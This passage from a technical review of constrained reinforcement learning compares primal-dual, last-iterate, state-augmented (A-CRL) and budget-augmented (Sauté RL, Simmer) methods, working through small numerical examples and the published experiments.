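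With K = 1, the algorithm becomes an ordinary primal-dual loop. As in the two-timescale proofs, the price must move slowly, so that the policy starts each round close to its new target. Let L be the largest gap between the logarithms of the policy's action probabilities and the target's. One policy step reduces L to at most

γ/(1 − γ) × (L + drift)²,

where the drift is how far the target moved. With γ = 0.99 and no drift, a gap of 0.001 shrinks to about 0.0001 after one step and 0.000001 after two. But for a gap of 0.02, the bound is 0.04, which guarantees no progress at all.

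The fastest rate for K = 1 therefore requires a good initial policy. The algorithm finds one by accurately solving the problem for the initial Lagrange multiplier before it starts updating the multiplier. After that, it needs about 1/ε^(2+3/2^K) evaluations. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3, and it approaches 2, the exponent for dual descent, as K grows. From an arbitrary initial policy, the single-step version needs about 1/ε⁵ evaluations.

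In the two-action problem, one step of the size used in the proof reaches the best response exactly, because the action doesn't affect later states. With τ = 0.1, no leak, a starting multiplier of 0.9 and a multiplier learning rate of 0.1, p starts at 0.73, reaches 0.42 after ten multiplier updates and never falls below 0.4. With the same starting multiplier and multiplier learning rate but no entropy bonus, the plain loop, which takes small gradient steps, cycled forever.

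Lu and colleagues tested the single-step version on a similar two-action problem with a limit of 0.3, where NPG-PD oscillated and their method settled. They set μ to 0.01, so by the formula above the policy should still exceed the limit by about 0.01. On two grid tasks with 21 and 25 states, their method converged faster than five others and didn't oscillate. They tried four settings for their method and up to 75 for some of the others, so tuning effort doesn't explain the result.

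The grid tests provide less evidence about the theorem, because the smallest learning rate tested for the Lagrange multiplier on the 25-state task was about 500 times larger than the proof allows. The method may well work at practical learning rates, but the evidence for that is experimental.

### Other last-iterate methods

Ding and colleagues' 2023 paper introduced two methods that update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together, without an inner loop. Regularised policy gradient primal-dual (RPG-PD) uses both an entropy bonus and a multiplier that decays towards zero, and needs about 1/ε⁶ updates. It also keeps every action's probability above a small floor, a requirement that Lu and colleagues consider impractical.

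Optimistic policy gradient primal-dual (OPG-PD) uses no regularisation. In each round, it takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the new point, and then uses them to take the real step from the original point. This counteracts the lag between multiplier and policy that causes the swings. The number of updates grows only as the square of ln(1/ε), but it also depends on problem-dependent constants that may be extremely large.

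In Ding and colleagues' experiment, which used the same step size for every method, both new methods ended within the limit. OPG-PD earned the highest reward, and RPG-PD earned slightly less because of its regularisation. A PID multiplier also barely oscillated but earned far less reward, so damping the oscillations was not enough to find a good policy.

Many of these proofs assume coverage, meaning that every state has some chance of being the starting state in training. A robot that always starts from its charging station doesn't satisfy this. Lu and colleagues' October results don't need coverage, but their grid tests don't show the benefit because every state was equally likely to be the starting point. In their comparison, they list RPG-PD as needing coverage, but Ding and colleagues state that it doesn't, and their theorem assumes only the Slater condition.

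The augmented Lagrangian method, the subject of the May 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues, breaks ties without moving the solution. Like APPO, it subtracts a penalty of (ρ/2)(C − d)² from the Lagrangian, unless the cost is well below the limit. The penalty is zero at the limit, so it leaves no lasting violation. After finding the best policy for the current λ, the method adds (ρ/2)(C − d) to λ. With ρ = 2 and λ = 0 in the two-action problem, the first policy has p = 0.9, and λ rises to 0.5. The next policy has p = 0.65. Each round halves the remaining error, so the tenth policy has p = 0.401.

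The inner problem is difficult because the effective multiplier, λ + ρ(C − d), depends on the policy's own total cost, so the reward changes as the agent learns. Standard methods for solving an MDP assume a fixed reward. Lu and colleagues prove that a projected form of policy improvement still works, using about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total.

The table compares the results for policies stored as tables, assuming exact gradients and leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

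| Method | Guarantee applies to | Evaluations for error ε | Needs coverage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | Average over training | 1/ε² | No | Needs a mixture policy |
| RPG-PD | Last policy | 1/ε⁶ | Disputed | Proved for one limit; floor on probabilities |
| OPG-PD | Last policy | ln²(1/ε) | Yes | Proved for one limit; constants may be huge |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Last policy | 1/ε⁶ | Yes | Inner loop with a changing reward |
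| Regularised dual descent | Policy solved at the final price | 1/ε² | No | Inner loop |
| Single-step version, any start | Policy solved at the final price | 1/ε⁵ | No | Very slow price updates |
| Single-step version, good start | Policy solved at the final price | 1/ε³·⁵ | No | Initial problem solved accurately |

### Deterministic policies

No deterministic memoryless policy does well in the two-action problem, but with continuous actions a good one often exists. For example, if the agent sets a throttle between 0 and 1, reward and cost both equal the setting, and the cost limit is 0.4, then keeping the throttle at 0.4 is optimal.

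In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada and Ding (2024) trained a deterministic policy directly, with quadratic regularisation of both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. They proved that both converge to the regularised solution, and tested the method on robot navigation and fluid control. Montenegro and colleagues point out that a deterministic policy may explore too little. They put the number of samples the method needs to reach an error of ε at order 1/ε¹⁸, or 10¹⁸ for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

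The C-PG algorithm adds noise during training and switches it off at deployment. The noise goes either into each action or, once per episode, into the policy's weights. When the noise is in the weights, suppose the cost changes by at most ℓ for each unit of distance the weights move. Switching off noise with standard deviation σ on each of n weights then changes the expected cost by at most ℓσ√n. The cost can rise or fall. For example, if the cost is the square of the throttle setting, a setting of 0.6 has an average cost of 0.37 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and a cost of 0.36 without it. If the cost were the square root of the setting, removing the noise would raise the average cost. An engineer should therefore measure the cost again after switching the noise off.

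C-PG handles several limits and continuous states, and it regularises only the Lagrange multiplier. The proof assumes gradient domination instead of using an entropy bonus. In its usual form, this assumption means that a policy with a near-zero gradient is also nearly optimal for the current multiplier, which rules out poor local optima. Under this assumption, C-PG needs about 1/ε² updates with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from samples. The final policy approaches the best deterministic policy.

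### The distance to large neural networks

Most of the strongest theorems apply to policies with a separate adjustable number for every state and action. Some extend to log-linear policies, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features, but the features must then represent the required quantities almost perfectly. To reach an error of ε, the approximation error can be at most of order ε⁴ in Lu and colleagues' October paper, ε⁸ for RPG-PD, and ε¹⁶ for the augmented Lagrangian method. For ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, ε¹⁶ is 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The papers define the error differently, so this comparison is rough.

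The other large assumption is that gradients are exact, but in practice an agent estimates the value of its actions from a limited number of episodes. Lu and colleagues also analyse the policy steps with inexact values, and their bound multiplies the largest error by 2/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 becomes 20, and the policy's total value is then guaranteed only to within about 60, on a scale of roughly 100. This is a worst case, and real training may do much better.

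In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) account for these estimation errors separately. Their analysis covers agents learning from their own exploration. In their experiment on a synthetic problem with linear structure, the regularised method was stable and oscillated less than the unregularised one.

For more general policies, *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) assumes bounds on two errors. The first is the critic's error in predicting values. The second is, roughly, how badly the policy's gradients fit the advantages in the states that an optimal policy would visit. The paper cites earlier work for the claim that rich neural networks keep the second error very small, but an engineer can't check this directly because the optimal policy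 is unknown.

Experiments with networks are encouraging but don't fill the gap. On continuous control tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, the augmented Lagrangian method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation. On a small grid with log-linear policies, PPO-Lagrangian, which has no such guarantee, matched the augmented Lagrangian method, while RPG-PD did poorly despite its theorem. An engineer training a large network can still use the entropy bonus, the leaking multiplier and the final round of training at a fixed multiplier, but will need to measure whether the resulting policy meets its limit.

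## Letting the policy see the price

The methods in the previous section stop the price, the Lagrange multiplier λ, from swinging, so that training ends with one good policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let it swing for as long as the agent operates. In their method, A-CRL, λ is an extra input to the policy, and a simple rule keeps updating it after training. As λ rises and falls, the agent switches between higher-cost and lower-cost behaviour, and its average cost over time meets the limit.

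### A patrol that no fixed weights produce

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues start from a monitoring problem with three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step in R₀. Each step away from R₁ has a cost of 1, with a limit of 2/3 per step, and the same holds for R₂. Tossing a fair coin between the two available moves solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

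A designer could try replacing the two requirements with bonuses of λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent does best by returning to R₀ at every second step. It then spends only half its time in R₁ and R₂, but the requirements add up to two-thirds. If either bonus is above 1, the agent does best by staying forever in the place with the larger bonus. The coin toss is a best response only when both bonuses equal 1, and every other policy is then a best response too, as in the two-action problem at λ = 1.

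### One policy for every price

A-CRL has a training phase and an operating phase. Training takes three steps:

1. Draw a starting state and a value of λ from a chosen range, and keep λ fixed for the whole run.
2. Compute the priced reward r − λ(c − d) at every step.
3. Train a policy that takes both the state and λ as inputs, using any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

If the network is flexible enough and training succeeds, this one policy gives a best response to every value of λ in the range. At a fixed λ, the limit d only adds a constant to the reward, so an engineer can change the limit later without retraining.

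In operation, the network's weights stay fixed and only λ changes:

1. Set λ to zero.
2. Run the policy at the current λ for T₀ steps, called an epoch.
3. Measure the average cost per step Ĉ and set λ to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as long as the agent operates.

The third step is the plain rule from training. Because that rule adds up past excesses, λ now records how far the agent's total cost exceeds what the limit allows. A large excess therefore pushes the agent towards lower-cost behaviour until it has reduced the excess. The remaining budget that *Saute RL* adds to the state also records past cost, but it counts down from a fixed total.

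A-CRL, unlike a mixture policy, keeps all the best responses in one network and selects among them based on how much of the long-run limit the agent has already used.

### The two-action problem, step by step

In the two-action problem, the best response is A when λ is below 1 and B when λ is above 1. Suppose each epoch lasts one step and η is 0.5. Playing A then raises λ by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and playing B lowers it by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Starting λ at 0.05 ensures that it never lands exactly on 1.

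| Step | λ before the step | Action | Total cost so far | Excess over 0.4 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | A | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.35 | A | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | A | 3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.95 | A | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.25 | B | 4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.05 | B | 4 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.85 | A | 5 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.15 | B | 5 | 1.8 |

At step 9, λ is back at 0.95, so the agent repeats the actions of steps 4 to 8 (A, B, B, A, B) forever. This pattern has an average cost of exactly 0.4 per step and earns the best possible reward, without any randomness. λ serves as the memory that the agent needs to follow it.

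The first three plays of A leave an excess cost of 1.8 that the agent never offsets. Its effect shrinks over time, and the average cost is only 0.02 above the limit after 100 steps and 0.0002 above it after 10,000. Starting λ at 0.95 would avoid the excess. But if an engineer resets λ to 0.05 at the start of every ten-step episode, the excess returns each time, and the agent plays A six times per episode instead of four.

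The maximum in the update rule limits how much credit the agent can save up. Suppose an operator keeps the agent on B for 100 steps. Without the maximum, λ would fall to about −20, and the agent would then play A 70 times in a row. With the maximum, λ stops at zero and the agent plays A four times before switching.

### The trajectory theorem

The main theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is about the run that the agent produces, not about any policy it uses along the way. If the policy is a best response at every λ and three further assumptions hold, then with probability one

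the limit of (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1})/T as T grows is at most d,

and the expected average reward in the long run is at least

P* − ηB²/2.

P* is again the best reward within the limit, and B is the largest possible difference between the cost of a step and the limit. In the two-action problem B is 0.6, so with η = 0.5 the theorem guarantees a reward of at least 0.31, and the agent earns 0.4. Reducing η to 0.01 raises the guarantee to 0.398, but an agent that starts at λ = 0.05 then plays action A 159 times before it first plays action B.

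(With several limits, the printed bound is too tight. The theorem defines B for each limit separately, but the proof uses it for the combined size of all the excesses. With m limits, the term should be mηB²/2.)

The proof that the agent meets the limit uses λ as a record of the excess. If the average cost stayed above the limit by ε, λ would have to grow by at least ηε per epoch forever. To rule this out, the proof tracks the squared distance between λ and the best price λ*. An update changes it, on average, by at most

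−2η(D(λ) − D(λ*)) + η²B².

This is negative whenever the dual function at λ is more than ηB²/2 above its minimum, so λ tends to move back towards λ*. The Slater condition ensures that all other values of λ lie in a bounded range. In the two-action problem, that range runs from 0.85 to 1.225, and in the table λ eventually cycles between 0.85 and 1.25.

A best response at price λ earns a reward of D(λ) − λ(d − C), where C is its cost. D(λ) is never below P*, so the reward can fall short of P* only through the second term, the credit that the Lagrangian gives for unspent budget. Squaring the update rule and summing over epochs shows that this credit averages at most ηB²/2 in the long run, because a larger average would eventually make λ² negative.

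This second argument needs the dual function only as an upper bound, so switching can succeed even when no single policy the network can represent does. In *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression*, Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2025) show that the average reward falls short of the lowest value of the network's own dual function by at most order η. In the earlier example, the network that could represent only "always A" and "always B" earns the full 0.4 by switching between them.

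### Where the assumptions can fail

Two of the three assumptions are mild. Costs must be bounded, and the Slater condition must hold, which rules out a limit of zero collisions.

The third assumption is that the average cost measured in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the long-run average cost of the policy at that λ. This is true in the two-action problem, even for one-step epochs, because there is only one state. In most problems it can fail, because each epoch starts where the previous one left the agent. Suppose a robot needs ten steps to walk from one region to another. In the first ten-step epoch after the policy switches to a new region, the robot spends no time there, although under that policy it would spend nearly all its time there in the long run.

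Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for this case. It requires epochs long enough to make the bias small and a dual function that rises steeply enough away from its minimum. The agent still meets the limit with probability one, but the guaranteed reward is lower by a further small amount that depends on the bias.

Longer epochs don't help if a policy's long-run cost differs from run to run. In an earlier example, a fair coin decided at the start of each run whether A would earn 2 or 1. When λ is between 1 and 2, the best response plays A only in the runs where it earns 2, so its expected cost is 0.5, but the cost the agent measures in any one run is either 1 or 0. Under A-CRL, λ would settle around 2 in the runs where A earns 2 and around 1 in the others. The agent would have an average cost of 0.4 in both and earn 0.6 per step overall, compared with the 0.8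 possible under a limit on expected cost. The reward guarantee fails here, but the agent stays within the limit in every run, which an operator may well prefer.

The theorem also assumes that training has found a best response to every price. Meeting the cost limit depends less on this assumption than the reward does, because even a wasteful policy stops λ from rising if it cuts its cost far enough at high prices. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) makes this precise by proving an identity for its own update rule. For the plain rule, the total excess over any period equals the change in λ divided by η, for any policy and any sequence of measurements, provided λ never hits zero or an upper bound. If λ stays in a narrow range, the measured average cost must be close to the limit, so an engineer can check a live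 system by watching λ.

### Four regions, and the delay from relearning

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on an agent that moves around a 10 × 10 square and has to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. They trained it for a million iterations with a basic policy-gradient algorithm, using rollouts of only 20 steps. After training, setting the price for one region to 5 and the others to zero sent the agent to that region from anywhere in the square. When they ran the trained agent, they updated the prices after every step with η = 0.01.

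All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements, most of them by a comfortable margin on average. Regions with stricter requirements tended to have higher multipliers. These results are good evidence that the switching works with a learned policy, even though one-step epochs give heavily biased cost estimates when the agent must travel. The small step size probably compensates, because λ changes little during a journey and in effect averages over many steps. But the requirements add up to only half the agent's time, and because the task had no reward to maximise, the experiment does not test the reward guarantee.

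In the three-place problem, the same researchers compared A-CRL with a plain primal-dual method that keeps training its policy as the multipliers change. The A-CRL agent changed its behaviour in the same epoch that λ₁ passed 1. With the primal-dual method, λ₁ passed 1 at around epoch 382,000, but the policy didn't change until around epoch 390,000 because it first had to relearn how to stay in R₁. At ten steps per epoch, the delay was about 80,000 steps, during which the shortfall in R₁ kept growing.

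Both methods met the requirements on average, so primal-dual training could in principle run forever instead. That would require estimating policy gradients on the live machine, which is much harder than updating one number. The length of the delay depends on the settings, however, and the researchers did not report a comparison at matched settings. The primal-dual run used a multiplier step size of 0.0025, compared with 0.5 for A-CRL.

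### Several agents sharing their prices

A team of agents can use the same idea to divide up work. In *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024), agents must jointly keep several regions covered, and a region counts as covered if any agent is in it. The agents coordinate only through the prices. When a region goes unvisited for too long, its price rises for every agent and one of them heads there. The paper proves that the team meets its requirements with probability one, and supports this with simulations that include intermittent communication and realistic robot navigation.

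Each agent needs information about which regions its teammates have covered to keep its own copy of the prices correct. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to networks in which every link works only some of the time, so the team may never be fully connected at any one moment. Agents pass single-bit messages about covered regions to the neighbours they can reach, and correct their prices when delayed information arrives.

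Under the plain rule, information from any time in the past would still affect the current price, so agents would need unlimited storage for messages. Agorio and colleagues therefore shrink the old price slightly at each update, so that older information has less effect. As with the leaking multiplier in the previous section, this shrinkage can leave a small lasting violation. The proof guarantees only that the agents meet the requirements to within a margin, which the designer can make as small as desired. In simulation, five robots met their requirements for patrolling six regions in every run.

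*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) applies the method to buildings with solar panels and batteries. Together, the buildings may draw an average of at most 27% of peak demand from the grid. They may postpone demand but must eventually meet it, so each building has a second price for that requirement. At every step, each building updates its grid price by comparing its own consumption with an equal share of the limit, then moves that price towards the average of its neighbours' grid prices.

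The averaging was essential. In a group of seven buildings, two had twice the demand of the others and so kept exceeding an equal share. When the buildings did not exchange prices, the grid prices of these two rose to the maximum of 15, and the group stayed within the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. With averaging, the same trained policies met both requirements at a cost within 0.1% of a central controller's.

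Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also trained policies at 414 fixed pairs of prices to test whether fixed prices would work. Only seven pairs kept grid use within the limit without an ever-growing backlog of demand. A-CRL needed just two policies, one for each type of building, which took 27 minutes to train and served up to 1,000 buildings. The method scales this well because one building's actions don't affect another's battery or demand. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues note that this assumption would not hold for robots sharing a workspace.

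### Choosing the range of prices for training

The policy can respond sensibly only to prices similar to those used in training, so the designer has to choose a range of training prices before knowing which ones will be needed in operation. The Slater condition gives an upper bound, but it is often loose, and too wide a range also has drawbacks.

Ko and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated mobile network. Their agent saves energy by switching off cells, subject to a limit on the share of users who lose service or receive less than 80% of the data rate they need. For each way of choosing prices, they trained five policies and compared them at three levels of service with policies trained separately for each level.

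| Prices used in training | Policies able to reach 3.1%, 4.5% and 10.1% of users affected | Energy saved compared with separate policies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 15 | 2, 4 and 1 of 5 | +0.9, +0.5 and −0.2 |
| 0.1 to 50 | 4, 4 and 5 of 5 | −6.8, −8.5 and −9.2 |
| Chosen by service level | 5, 5 and 5 of 5 | +0.1, −0.3 and +0.2 |

With the narrow range, most policies could not reach the strictest or the loosest service level at any value of the multiplier. More of them could with the wide range, but only 28% of the training samples fell within the service levels of interest, and the agent saved much less energy.

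The last row is Ko and colleagues' own method, ATTUNE. It draws a service level at random and looks up the corresponding price in a table that it corrects as the policy changes during training. This spreads training evenly over behaviours instead of over prices. Doing so matters most where a large change in price barely changes behaviour, because sampling prices evenly would then use many samples on nearly identical policies.

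In wireless power control, every user has a minimum data rate and therefore a price. Uslu and colleagues draw the training prices from simulated runs of the operating phase, so that the policy is trained on the prices it will encounter in operation. They also train a second network to predict good starting prices from the layout of the wireless network. This shortens the early period in which prices rise from zero and users may fall below their minimum rates. *A State-Augmented Approach for Learning Optimal Resource Management Decisions in Wireless Networks* (2022) had already combined the two techniques in a smaller test with 12 transmitter-receiver pairs.

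### Running the method on a live system

Because λ keeps adjusting, the agent can adapt to conditions that differ from those in training. In Ko and colleagues' simulations, a single policy adapted to changes in the service target and the traffic load without retraining. At light load, it saved about seven percentage points more energy than a policy with fixed behaviour, because the price fell when few users were affected. It also worked alongside separately trained load-balancing software, and the share of affected users ended within half a percentage point of the target in all 20 pairings.

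The adaptation takes time, and the agent can exceed the limit in the meantime. Ko and colleagues update the price once per simulated day by multiplying it by

exp(0.5 × (measured share − target)/target).

If twice the permitted share of users is affected, the price rises by 65%. It can fall by at most 39% per update, even if no user is affected, so a price that is 20 times too high needs at least six simulated days to come down. In tests under constant conditions, the price took two to nine simulated days to settle. For sudden overloads, Ko and colleagues suggest a separate guard that stops the agent from switching off cells when traffic is unusually high.

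Such delays are acceptable when the limit is on an average bill or service level. A guarantee on the long-run average is of little use for limiting collisions with people, because the theorem allows any number of collisions in the first year. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend average limits for managing resources where brief spikes do no harm.

If the price stays at its upper bound while the cost remains too high, Ko and colleagues treat this as a sign that the system may need recalibration or retraining.

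Frequent switching may also have drawbacks that the model leaves out, such as wear on equipment. In the mobile network, a cell had to stay on or off for at least 300 seconds after each change, which limited the number of switches however the price moved. Ko and colleagues found no significant increase in switching from updating the price during operation.

A-CRL depends most of all on measuring cost after deployment. A policy with fixed behaviour needs cost measurements only in training and testing, where a simulator can count every collision or unit of energy. With A-CRL, any error in the live measurement directly affects the agent's behaviour. If a sensor in the two-action problem missed half of the plays of A, λ would settle where the measured cost averages 0.4, the limit, while the true cost would average 0.8.

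## Showing the agent its remaining budget

A limit on the long-run average lets an agent overspend now and make up for it later. This doesn't work for some limits. If a drone's battery runs out in mid-air, using less power the next day doesn't help. For such limits, the agent can observe its remaining budget instead of a Lagrange multiplier. Sootla and colleagues use this approach in Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", which adds the remaining budget to the state and penalises the agent heavily after it overspends. The penalty replaces the explicit constraint, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the problem without a multiplier.

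### From a total to a running balance

Suppose costs are never negative and the discounted cost of an episode may be at most d. After t steps, the agent has d − (c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁) left. Dividing this by γᵗ gives the remaining budget zₜ, which starts at z₀ = d and follows

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ.

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 reduces a budget of 4 to 3, which is enough to cover a cost of 3.33 at the next step. Without discounting, z is the budget minus the total cost so far. Sootla and colleagues used this version in all their experiments.

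The next z depends only on the current z and the current cost, so the state and z together form the state of an ordinary MDP. Because costs are never negative, z can't recover once it falls below zero. The total therefore stays within the limit exactly when z is never negative, and a designer can check that at every step. The reshaped reward is

r if z ≥ 0, and −n if z < 0,

where n is a large number. (The original version minimises a task cost, so its signs are reversed.) The penalty replaces the reward, so an agent that overspends early also loses everything it could have earned afterwards.

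The formula checks z before each action, so in an endless task the penalty for overspending comes one step later. In a ten-step episode, overspending on the last step would bring no penalty, and the best policy in the two-action problem would play A five times on a budget of 4. The examples below prevent this by checking z after each action.

In the two-action problem with ten steps and a budget of 4, z falls by 1 each time the agent plays A. One optimal policy plays A until z reaches zero and then plays B, like the counting agent described earlier. It earns as much as the random policy earns on average, and it never exceeds the budget.

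### A finite penalty is still a price

A limit on expected cost violates Bellman's principle of optimality. Sootla and colleagues prove that Bellman's equation holds again when the state includes the remaining budget z and n is finite, so the best policy needs only the current state and z. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that change continuously with the state and action.

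They also prove that as the penalty n grows, the best achievable value approaches the best value under an infinite penalty. If an optimal policy under an infinite penalty has a finite value, it solves the problem with an almost-sure constraint, because any chance of overspending would make its value minus infinity.

Training requires a finite penalty, which discourages overspending but doesn't rule it out. Suppose A costs 5 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise. With a budget of 4, an infinite penalty rules A out. With n = 200, the value Sootla and colleagues used on one task, the best policy plays A in the last four steps, when few steps remain to penalise, and overspends in about one episode in 250. Any n above 999 would prevent this, but a rarer accident would require a larger n. The convergence result is about values, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy for any particular n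 is safe with probability one. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a large n may be a poor approximation in some settings.

### What random costs take away

Under an almost-sure constraint, an action's highest possible cost matters more than its average cost. Suppose A costs 3 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so its average cost is still 1. The agent must have at least 3 units left before each play of A, so it must stop after the first play that costs 3, leaving 1 unit unspent. It plays A 2.95 times per episode on average, compared with 4 under a limit on the expected total. If A instead costs 5 with probability 1/5, its average cost is still 1, but the agent can never play it and earns nothing.

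Sootla and colleagues accept that the constraint is too strict for some applications. In their Safety Gym tests, they fixed the hazard's position because a random layout could have made the constraint impossible to satisfy.

### Experiments with Sauté RL

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and, in most tests, ran the resulting policies 100 times per seed. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, they applied Sauté to PPO, soft actor-critic and PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). All three versions stayed within the budget in every run. The Lagrangian versions sometimes overspent, as did constrained policy optimisation (CPO). They describe the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, but 100 runs of a policy without overspending are compatible with a 3% chance of overspending per run.

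On a double pendulum, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met their limit on average by spending a lot from some starting positions and little from others. The best policy in the earlier coin-toss example does the same.

In Car Goal, a simulated car must reach a goal next to a hazardous area. The table shows results from the training runs, not from separate tests of the final policies.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
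|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a limit | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Sauté TRPO earned about 5% less reward than unconstrained TRPO and almost never entered the hazard. However, the comparison reflects the difference between the two kinds of limit more than the difference between the algorithms. Sootla and colleagues set the budget to about 20, the average cost of unconstrained TRPO. The Lagrangian methods could therefore meet a limit on average cost without changing their behaviour, even if some episodes cost 50 or more.

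Sauté TRPO also exceeded its budget occasionally. If 99% of episodes had zero cost and the average cost was 0.22, the other 1% must have averaged at least 22. In nearly all episodes, it left its whole budget unused. Tuning was also uneven, because Lagrangian TRPO and CPO used default settings on this task while Sauté TRPO and the PID method did not.

A robot-arm task called Reacher is a better test, because its budget of 10 was well below the average cost of 18.2 without a constraint. The 99th percentile of cost was 9.1 for Sauté TRPO, 10.9 for the PID method, 13.2 for CPO and 14.9 for Lagrangian TRPO, and all four earned almost the same reward. The Lagrangian methods had not converged, so their percentiles might have improved with more training.

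On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget, z, from the policy. The agent then spent far less than its budget and performed much worse, presumably because it couldn't tell how close it was to the penalty. On the single pendulum, hiding z made little difference. Every episode started from nearly the same position, so spending was similar at the same point in each episode. An engineer who tests only on a task like this could wrongly conclude that z is unnecessary.

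**Training for many budgets.** The budget enters the problem only as the starting value of z, so an operator can change it without retraining. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, but they overspent in a few runs. Drawing a new budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode improved compliance. Sootla and colleagues normally divide z by the budget to keep it between 0 and 1. When training uses several budgets, they all need the same divisor. Otherwise every episode starts at z = 1, and the policy's input doesn't show which budget applies.

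**Choosing the penalty.** On the double pendulum, the average reward was 75 with the penalty n set to 0, 84 with n = 1,000 and 76 with n = 100,000. Even n = 0 discourages the agent from exceeding the cost limit, because it replaces a positive reward with zero. Raising n to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the limit, but values of 10,000 and above produced new outliers in both cost and reward. Sootla and colleagues attribute these to numerical problems. With n = 100,000, the value network has to predict both ordinary totals of around 80 and penalties in the millions. The differences between settings were modest, and at every n at least 95% of runs stayed below the cost limit of 40.

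### Scheduling the budget during training

Sauté RL doesn't limit how far the agent exceeds its budget while it learns. *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation* (2022), by four of Sauté RL's developers, presents Simmer to address this. Because z can start at any value, the trainer can change the budget from one episode to the next. If the real limit is 25 and the training budget is 10, an inexperienced agent can exceed its training budget by up to 15 without breaking the real limit.

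One version, PI-Simmer, adjusts the budget with proportional-integral control, the same kind of feedback Stooke and colleagues applied to the multiplier. Another, Q-Simmer, learns the adjustments through online Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Both work with almost-sure constraints and with limits on average cost.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that scheduling the budget can significantly reduce violations during training under almost-sure constraints. For average limits, a PID Lagrangian method with Simmer had the lowest rate of cost during training. Scheduling the budget also stabilised algorithms that didn't observe z, but it worked better when they did. The researchers describe their test environments as rather simple and don't claim to have solved safe exploration.

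### Charging only the episodes that overspend

A Lagrangian method penalizes every unit of cost, including units within the budget. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) penalizes only the episodes that exceed the budget. It includes the cost so far in the agent's state. The agent receives no penalty while its total cost is within the budget. At the step where the total first exceeds the budget, the penalty is λ times the whole cost so far, and after that it is λ times each new cost. An episode with total cost C therefore receives a total penalty of λC if C exceeds the budget and zero otherwise.

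In the ten-step example, an agent that plays A k times in an episode earns k if k is at most 4, and (1 − λ)k otherwise. For any λ above 0.6, its best policy is to play A exactly four times. No Lagrangian penalty with a fixed multiplier reliably produces this policy.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ always gives a policy whose expected cost is within the limit. Their sufficient value is

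λ ≥ (R_free − R_safe)/φ,

where R_free is the best reward without a limit and R_safe is the best reward with no overspending at all. φ is the limit minus the largest expected cost that any policy can incur from episodes within the limit. In the two-action problem, a policy can use exactly 4 in every episode, so φ is zero and the formula gives no finite λ, although any value above 0.6 works. The theorem is least useful where an agent can use its whole budget safely.

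The paper illustrates the method with three routes and a limit of 4 on expected cost. Two routes have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. Every route must have a probability of at least 0.1, except under the hard constraint of Sauté RL. The new penalty selects the cheap route once λ passes 1, while a Lagrangian price has to pass 2.5. Both then earn 4 on average, compared with 3 for Sauté RL. (The expected cost is 3.4, not the printed 3.8.)

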